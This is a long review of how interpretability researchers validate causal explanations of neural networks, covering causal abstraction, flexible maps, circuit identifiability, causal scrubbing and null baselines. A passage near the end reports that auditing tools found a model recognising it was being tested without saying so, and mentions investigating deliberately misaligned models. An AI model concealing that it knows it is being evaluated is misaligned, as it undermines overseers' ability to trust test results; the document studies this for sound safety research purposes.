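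The language-model experiment used indirect object identification and four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable was whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two names. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates at a middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the non-linear map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. The alignment was worse for the two smaller models after training, perhaps because their activations had become less varied and gave the map less information.

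The theorem assumes that the network does the task, but IIA can be high even when it doesn't. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so an untrained network still gives its wrong answers on those pairs. Swapping between two different inputs produces a mixed code, which the map can convert into an activation that gives the right answer. Random pairs almost never contain the same input twice, so the average IIA can be close to 100%. Measuring the network's accuracy without swaps would reveal this problem, but it doesn't help with a trained network that already gives the right answers.

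The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The scores of rotations tracked the model's own performance most closely and came near perfect only at the end.

This pattern is some evidence that the trained model represents the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

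### Where the flexible maps failed

In the main language-model experiment, the training and test sentences differed but shared some names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still scored perfectly, and a rotation scored reasonably well. Evidently, the map for the untrained model had learned something about particular names, while the trained model contained a signal common to all names.

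This is the most useful control in the study because it separates a network that can do the task from one that can't, but it doesn't determine which algorithm the trained network uses.

The equality task produced a different kind of failure. One of the three algorithms stores only the first object's identity. Its IIA stayed near 50%, about chance, with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1.28 million pairs, it scored no more than 55% even on those pairs. When they trained it on only 1,000 pairs, it scored over 99% on them, apparently because it could memorise that many answers.

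They suggest that the trained network makes the first object hard to recover by giving similar activations to inputs that share the same two comparisons. At the third layer, the smallest distance they found between two such inputs was 0.0003, compared with 0.015 between inputs that differed in at least one comparison. The activations still encoded the object's identity, but it changed them very little. Tests using a non-linear map of limited size can thus still rule out an algorithm, although this map fit the other two at every layer.

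A third task tested the maps on networks with a known mechanism. The network had to compute

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm computes the two expressions in brackets and joins them with "or". The other computes "x₃ = x₄" and "x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆", and joins those with "and". Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to build one algorithm or the other into a network's second layer, then tested each network for both algorithms.

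| Algorithm built in | Rotation, built-in algorithm | Rotation, other algorithm | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" expressions joined by "or" | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | close to 1.00 |
| One comparison and an "or", joined by "and" | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | close to 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map did not distinguish the two algorithms. The task was easy for rotations, however, because training had put each variable in its own neurons.

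### The dilemma and the debate over probes

Researchers who allow only rotations will miss variables stored in another form, such as the sequence code in small recurrent networks, but allowing any reversible map can lead them to find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

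Researchers had faced the same trade-off with probes. A small probe may miss information that the activations contain, while a large one may compute the property itself. As a control, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe to predict arbitrary labels unrelated to the network. If it learns those labels just as easily, its accuracy on the real property means little. Voita and Titov (2020) measured how short a description of the labels becomes with the probe's help, which penalizes complicated probes. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported accuracy and complexity together instead of settling on one probe. Sutter and colleagues judged that none of these proposals resolved the question.

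Interventions can avoid the problem because the network itself has to act on the altered state, but only if the map is simple. A flexible map can produce an altered state that leaves the network almost nothing to compute. Some remedies for probes also apply to interventions. For example, Arora and colleagues' control with arbitrary output words is a version of Hewitt and Liang's control for probes.

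### An older argument about rocks and computers

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to a long-running dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a naive account of computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program. For example, a rock passes through a series of slightly different states as it warms in the sun. If someone labels the first state as a program's first step, the second as its second, and so on, then the rock has run the program under those labels.

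David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the labels on the rock are not enough, because they only match one sequence of events. The object must also have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and its parts must affect one another as the computation requires, even in situations that never arise.

The maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem pass this test because each variable has its own coordinate and the algorithm correctly predicts the result of changing any of them. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger argument for triviality than the original arguments.

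Their response is to accept that the network implements the algorithm, in a minimal sense, but to deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Even a contrived map gives someone a way to control the output in the algorithm's terms. They illustrate the gap with a small circuit for the equality task that stores only two values:

- D₁: whether the first pair matches
- D₂: the final answer, computed directly from all four objects

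The circuit never stores whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so a reversible change of variables recovers that information. Under that change, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately.

But the matching interventions are strange. To make the first pair count as different while leaving the second comparison alone, an experimenter must set D₁ to "no" and replace the rule for D₂ so that it indicates whether the second pair differs. Many people would deny that such a circuit compares the pairs separately. Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to our usual expectation that an explanation will predict cases we haven't tested.

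Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to solve the task with arrows too. That prediction holds only if the child's own processing applies the same comparison to arrows, and a map fitted to the faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict whether language models would succeed on altered tasks, such as a price question in Turkish lira.

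They understate the problem when they reply that even multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn the maps that the theorem promises. That is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. For the others, such maps scored high even on untrained networks.

The results with new names support the appeal to generalisation much better. The maps for untrained models did work on new sentences with familiar names, so a test of generalisation is informative only if the new inputs change whatever the map might have memorised.

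### Linear maps can also invent a variable

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes cases in which a linear map links causally unrelated features and the result imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the resulting intervention made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

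*Parasite Features* compared rotations with a more flexible map that combines a rotation and a general linear map. Rotations failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility, but the more flexible map was more likely to find a spurious pathway, so the trade-off exists even among linear maps. The paper still recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the pathways they find are parasitic.

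*Position* (2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions that a causal claim depends on. Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. One assumption of causal abstraction is that the match between network and algorithm holds under intervention. Listing the assumptions shows readers which further experiments could overturn the claim, though it doesn't test them.

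### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

The theorem needs very flexible maps, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found too many explanations with much simpler maps. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability similarly determine a unique explanation, and chose networks small enough to check the candidates one by one.

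Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

**Starting from a circuit.** They tried every combination of neurons and connections, removing the rest of the network each time, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations.

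A neuron that adds the two inputs shows how one activation can support two interpretations.

| Inputs | Activation | Cut between 0 and 1 | Cut between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | false | false |
| (0, 1) | 1 | true | false |
| (1, 0) | 1 | true | false |
| (1, 1) | 2 | true | true |

The neuron is an OR gate with the first cut and an AND gate with the second. The rest of the circuit can rule out some labels, because later gates must be consistent with earlier ones. Even so, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 across all 85 circuits.

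XOR has many formulas, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 that could fit in a network of this depth. They started with two of them and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values, accepting only alignments with an IIA of 100%. They found 159, with at least one for each formula, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

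They repeated the experiment with other logic gates, random seeds and layer sizes. The median number of explanations grew very quickly with network size.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Circuit interpretations | Perfect alignments with an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. The circuit figures are underestimates because Méloux and colleagues had to skip circuits that included most of the network.

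### Whether the excess disappears in larger models

Unlike these networks, language models do many tasks with the same weights, which might reduce the number of explanations that fit. Méloux and colleagues tested this by training networks on up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per network fell as they increased the number of gates to four, but showed no clear change after that. Training to a lower error or adding noise to the inputs didn't solve the problem either.

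They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 that worked. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. This shows that realistic data doesn't prevent the problem, but it is weaker evidence that larger networks have it too, because the part they searched was as small as their other networks.

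*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests for multiple explanations in pretrained language models from three families. It takes the group of neurons that a demonstration would report for a natural-language question and tests every subset of that group. Alternative explanations were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. Multiple explanations therefore also occur outside toy networks, although the problem may be smaller for a model's most confident answers.

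### Why so many circuits pass

Some of the excess comes from redundancy. Suppose a network computes XOR in two separate copies and answers "true" if either copy does. The network still answers correctly if a researcher keeps only the first copy, only the second, or just the two together. The two copies therefore give three perfect circuits, and five copies would give 31.

Each of these circuits is enough to do the task, but only the complete one describes how the network normally works. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing a part outside the proposed circuit. If the base answer is "false", inserting a "true" into the second copy changes the answer, so an explanation that leaves out that copy is incomplete. The strictness loss in InterpBench penalises this kind of influence from outside the circuit.

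Méloux and colleagues favour criteria of this kind. They point out that full causal abstraction, unlike the usual practice, requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out a component. They doubt that simplicity alone can select the right explanation, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

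Méloux and colleagues allowed only true-or-false variables, which also increases the number of explanations that fit. The neuron in the table above stores how many inputs are 1. "OR" and "AND" each keep part of that information, so an explanation with a three-valued variable could replace both. The restriction explains some of the competing labels, but it doesn't so easily explain why two formulas can both pass every swap.

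### Inputs that always agree

Sometimes two explanations fit the data equally well. Suppose a network's two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The network copies x₁ to an internal neuron, copies that neuron to the output, and ignores x₂. The proposed algorithm also copies its input to an internal variable and then to the output.

A researcher could match the algorithm's input with x₂ by mistake. The wrong alignment would pass every test on these inputs, because the network's output would match the algorithm's prediction both in ordinary runs and when the internal neuron is set to 0 or 1. It would fail on (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 but the algorithm, given x₂ as its input, predicts 0.

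Adding the condition x₁ = x₂ to the explanation prevents the wrong prediction, but the explanation still gives the wrong input as the cause. In this example, running the network on (1, 0) shows which input is the cause. With text, when two properties nearly always occur together, it may be hard to write a natural sentence that has one without the other.

### Which differences are harmless

Some differences between explanations matter no more than a choice of units. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) identify these differences for representations in which each concept occupies a block of coordinates, such as a group of sparse autoencoder features, and researchers always intervene on whole blocks. Two training runs might find the same blocks but use different coordinates inside them.

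Zaghw and colleagues prove that any reversible change within a block preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks. Moving coordinates to new positions also preserves these abstractions if the researcher keeps track of which concept the coordinates belong to. Every other kind of change breaks at least one abstraction.

Their example of a harmful change has two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and y₂, which equals x₂. The table shows what setting x₁ to 0 does to y₁ and y₂.

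| (x₁, x₂) | (y₁, y₂) | (y₁, y₂) after setting x₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

In the new coordinates, the intervention copies y₂ into y₁ instead of setting y₁ to a fixed value. Both x₁ and x₂ can still be recovered, but x₁ no longer has a block of its own. In the circuit that stores the first comparison and the final answer, the second comparison likewise has no block of its own, because it depends on both stored values.

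A small experiment with artificial data supports the theorem. Zaghw and colleagues trained autoencoders independently and transferred interventions from one to another with maps fitted block by block. The interventions had approximately the same effects after transfer.

The result helps researchers tell whether the alternative alignments they find are different explanations. Two alignments that differ only inside a block are the same explanation in different coordinates, but they may be different explanations if they mix the blocks differently. The theorem assumes that the blocks already support a causal abstraction, so it can't show that a researcher has found the right ones.

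### Whether there should be one explanation

Having many explanations is sometimes acceptable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats it as normal in causal abstraction for several alignments to connect the same network and algorithm. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic quantities and identical predictions. They argue that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, and that stating this goal resolves the dispute over the dormant pathway in GPT-2. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald for the point that whether such a case counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

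This is a good defence of explanations that agree wherever they both apply, such as the two boundary algorithms for Alpaca's price task.

The defence is less convincing when explanations make different predictions. The two alignments for the correlated inputs give different predictions for (1, 0), and a circuit that omits a working copy wrongly implies that changing the copy will have no effect. In each case, at least one explanation is wrong about the network, even if it has passed every test so far.

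More interventions can expose such errors, but nobody can run them all on a large model. The XOR network has six hidden neurons, so there are 63 groups of neurons to test. For one layer of 4,096 neurons, the number of groups has more than 1,200 digits.

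## What counts as enough validation, compared across the cases

Since nobody can run every possible intervention on a large model, researchers must decide which tests are enough to accept an explanation. Mueller and colleagues found in a 2024 survey that most studies used ad hoc evaluations, which makes their results hard to compare. Researchers have proposed several general standards, but the same result can meet one and fail another.

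### Replacing everything that should not matter

Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the replacements that a hypothesis permits, then checks whether the network still does its task. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, illustrates the method with a network that takes three numbers and outputs "true" if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C doesn't matter.

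The procedure starts with a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. At each component, it picks a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. These picks are invented:

| Component | What the new input must share | Input picked |
|---|---|---|
| D | One of the first two numbers is above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The first number is above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (9, 1, 2) |
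| B | The second number is 3 or less, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 6) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 7, 5) |

The network then computes D from activations that come from three unrelated inputs. A gets only its first number from (9, 1, 2), and its other two come from another random input. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still "true".

The score compares the network's average loss before and after scrubbing. It is 100% if the loss stays the same, and 0% if the loss rises to what it would be with shuffled answers. Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Two versions that each explained some of the attention heads in detail scored 88% and 84%, and a version that combined them scored 72%. The first explanation of a two-layer model that continues repeated phrases scored 35%, and adding several pathways raised this to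 86%.

The scores tend to fall as an explanation gets more specific, because it then permits more replacements. The test of the full parentheses explanation combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. Such a mixture may be far from any state the model reaches in an ordinary run, so a low score doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

Redwood Research replaces a component's activations with activations from other inputs, not with zeros or averages, because the hypothesis is only that the component carries no relevant information. The network may still depend on the component's usual output, as the bracket-tracking network in InterpBench did.

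A high score can also mislead. Suppose one component adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, a second adds 1, and a third subtracts 1. A hypothesis that includes only the first component omits two whose effects cancel. If the random replacements for those two contribute nothing on average, the log-odds stay at 3 and the omission goes unnoticed. GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name contains heads that, like the third component, lower the log-odds of the right answer. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because both divide the inputs into the same groups.

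Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that he didn't know whether scores such as 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong, or that it was mostly right but missed some minor factors. He also reported mediocre results for the GPT-2 name circuit, and Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months later. But when another researcher applied the test to small networks that do modular arithmetic, the published explanation held up well, so the method does not reject every explanation.

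### Comparing with networks that have nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, and recommends running each method on null cases as well. A null case is a system without the mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights. The comparison gives a p-value:

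p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of null networks)

If a trained network has an IIA of 0.90 and 20 random networks all score lower, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If five of them score 0.90 or more, p is 6/21, or 0.29, and the trained network's score is poor evidence of anything training produced.

The paper applies this test to linear probes on every layer of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly reinitialised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

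Random networks do so well because much of the information is already in the words. In Pythia-160m, a probe on the initial word embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude, and a probe still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. The null test therefore measures what training added, but a trained network could still use information that a random one only passes along.

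Besides full randomisation, researchers can create a null case by randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations, shuffling the labels or using an earlier training checkpoint. Some of these controls need only one extra run of the model, so they are practical for large models too.

The same comparison with random networks applies to interchange interventions. It would have shown that flexible maps could align an algorithm with untrained Pythia models when the test sentences reused familiar names. But a trained network can score higher than every random one and still fit several incompatible algorithms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that beating a null case is a minimal requirement, and recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one.

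It also criticises the habit of reporting IIA as a single number without a margin of error. For example, Dalton's swaps of the carry in the second Olmo model succeeded on 8 of 64 pairs, which gives a standard 95% interval for the true rate of about 6% to 23%.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues had already applied formal tests to circuits. One published circuit passed a test for having no unnecessary parts. In two others, the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

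### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Position* starts with the claim and identifies what evidence that claim needs, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three levels of causal question. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What the answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can read refusal from this layer |
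| Intervention | Does setting the activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusals on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked for that prompt |

Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. A successful intervention on refusal at one layer also doesn't establish that the layer contains the only refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of attack.

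Interventions and counterfactuals differ because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts both before and after an intervention, the intervention may have changed none of its decisions or reversed all of them. Finding out which requires comparing the decisions prompt by prompt.

*Position* argues that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is true in medicine, where a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. But an interchange intervention can verify a counterfactual about a network's output, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention. It is much harder to verify that the intervention altered only the concept of refusal, and many interpretability claims depend on that.

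The hierarchy is most useful for spotting claims that go beyond their evidence. For example, a sparse autoencoder's accurate reconstruction of the activations is evidence about association and doesn't show what the model uses.

### When one cause backs up another

Most interventions rest on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which a component causes an output if the output would have been different without it. Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that this idea misses causes when each of several is enough to produce the output on its own.

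In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1.

| Input | Change | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Set both to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing one neuron at a time suggests that neither matters. Removing both shows that they matter together, and swapping a 1 into either neuron when the input is 0 shows that each can produce the output alone. A researcher who only swapped values from inputs of 0 into inputs of 1 would miss both neurons.

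Real backups can be harder to find. In GPT-2 small, a swap into one of the backup heads for the name task may have little effect while the main heads are working, so a component that seems unnecessary may still be part of the mechanism. Testing all pairs of the model's 144 heads would take 10,296 experiments, and testing larger groups would take far more.

### Judging an explanation by its use

Another standard is what an explanation lets people predict, detect or fix. Shlegeris came to prefer this standard because he thinks fully faithful explanations are infeasible for anything larger than toy models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress on them.

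Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may catch fewer problems. Another is the growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved.

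Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an example of this standard in practice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful descriptions, but the descriptions still helped auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The team checked these cases with independent methods. On a benchmark that requires investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents did better with these descriptions than without them.

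*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons with other practical tools. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These comparisons are valuable because they show whether an explanation adds anything to a simpler tool, which a high IIA doesn't show.

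But an intervention can be useful without revealing the mechanism the model normally uses, as the dormant pathway in GPT-2 showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness needs null cases and margins of error, because a method can do well by chance. *Position* accepts that researchers can judge methods by their use, but argues that they still need causal assumptions to predict when success on a test will carry over to deployment. This matters most for rare or hidden misbehaviour, where researchers have few real examples to test a detector on.

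### The cases side by side

The table applies seven criteria to the main claims from the earlier cases:

- **Sufficient:** changing the proposed part produces the predicted change in the output.
- **Necessary:** removing the part impairs the behaviour.
- **Specific:** the part carries the claimed feature without others, or changing it leaves other features alone.
- **Natural:** the intervention avoids states and pathways that ordinary inputs don't produce.
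- **Transfer:** the result holds for new inputs.
- **Baseline:** the result beats a null case or agrees with whole-state patching.
- **Unique:** the tests rule out rival explanations.

"Partly" means limited or mixed support, "no" means that the claim failed the test, and a dash means that there is no reported result.

| Claim | Sufficient | Necessary | Specific | Natural | Transfer | Baseline | Unique |
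|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT computes a relation from the logic tree | partly | – | – | – | – | partly | – |
| The equality network stores both comparisons | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes | partly |
| Alpaca compares the price with each bound | yes | – | – | no | yes | yes | partly |
| InterpBench networks use their built-in circuits | yes | partly | partly | – | partly | – | – |
| LLaMA-2 has concept directions at its last layer | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes | partly |
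| Weekday circles carry the starting day | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | partly |
| Llama-3.1 answers month questions by ordinary addition | yes | partly | – | – | yes | – | partly |
| Small GRUs store sequences by magnitude | yes | – | yes | – | – | partly | partly |
| A direction in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP carries name position | partly | no | – | no | yes | no | – |
| A direction in GPT-2's residual stream carries it | yes | – | partly | – | yes | partly | – |
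| "Cherished" still carries sentiment at layer 10 of Qwen | yes | – | – | – | – | no | – |
| DAS finds the natural gender mechanism despite planted pathways | yes | – | – | no | – | – | no |
| One particular circuit explains the XOR network | yes | – | – | – | – | – | no |

Every claim has a test of sufficiency, because interchange interventions and DAS both test for a predicted output. Only three claims have a test of necessity, and only three have a test of natural states. Testing necessity takes a separate experiment, and backup components can make its result misleading. In the month task, setting 28 neurons to zero severely damaged ordinary addition, but this supports the claim about months only indirectly.

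All three claims tested for natural states failed, but this doesn't mean that most interventions use the wrong mechanism, because Liu and Chen planted their pathways to create failures, and Makelov and colleagues set out to demonstrate an illusion. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen rarely found signs of such pathways, although their test misses many. The "no" for Alpaca is also milder, because Grant and colleagues found unnatural states when they repeated the price experiment but did not find that those states activated a hidden pathway.

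Baselines are more common, but they test different things. The random rotations and untrained model in the Alpaca study help rule out a chance alignment. They can't show whether the learned region changes the output more than the whole state does, the comparison that counted against "cherished". The direction in GPT-2's MLP is the only claim in the table with both kinds of baseline. It failed both because swapping the whole layer had no such effect and a direction trained on a random MLP worked even better.

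No claim gets a "yes" for uniqueness. Most studies compared only a few hypotheses, which can show that one fits better than another but not that it is the only one that fits. In the equality network, the algorithm that stores the first object failed when tested with rotations, but flexible maps fitted both of the other algorithms at every layer. For LLaMA-2, the same predictions are compatible with different angles between concepts.

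The lack of a test for natural states matters little for LLaMA-2's concept directions, because they are at the last layer and there are no later layers in which steering could activate a dormant pathway. It matters much more for a direction in the middle of a network, if the claim is that the network normally uses that direction.

Some results seem to disagree only because they concern claims of different strength. Both studies of months are consistent with the circles carrying the starting month, and they conflict only over whether the model does its arithmetic on the circles. Similarly, swapping activations along the MLP direction in GPT-2 can change the model's answers, but the direction doesn't explain the model's normal behaviour. The swap's success on new sentences doesn't support that explanation, because it can activate the same dormant pathway there.
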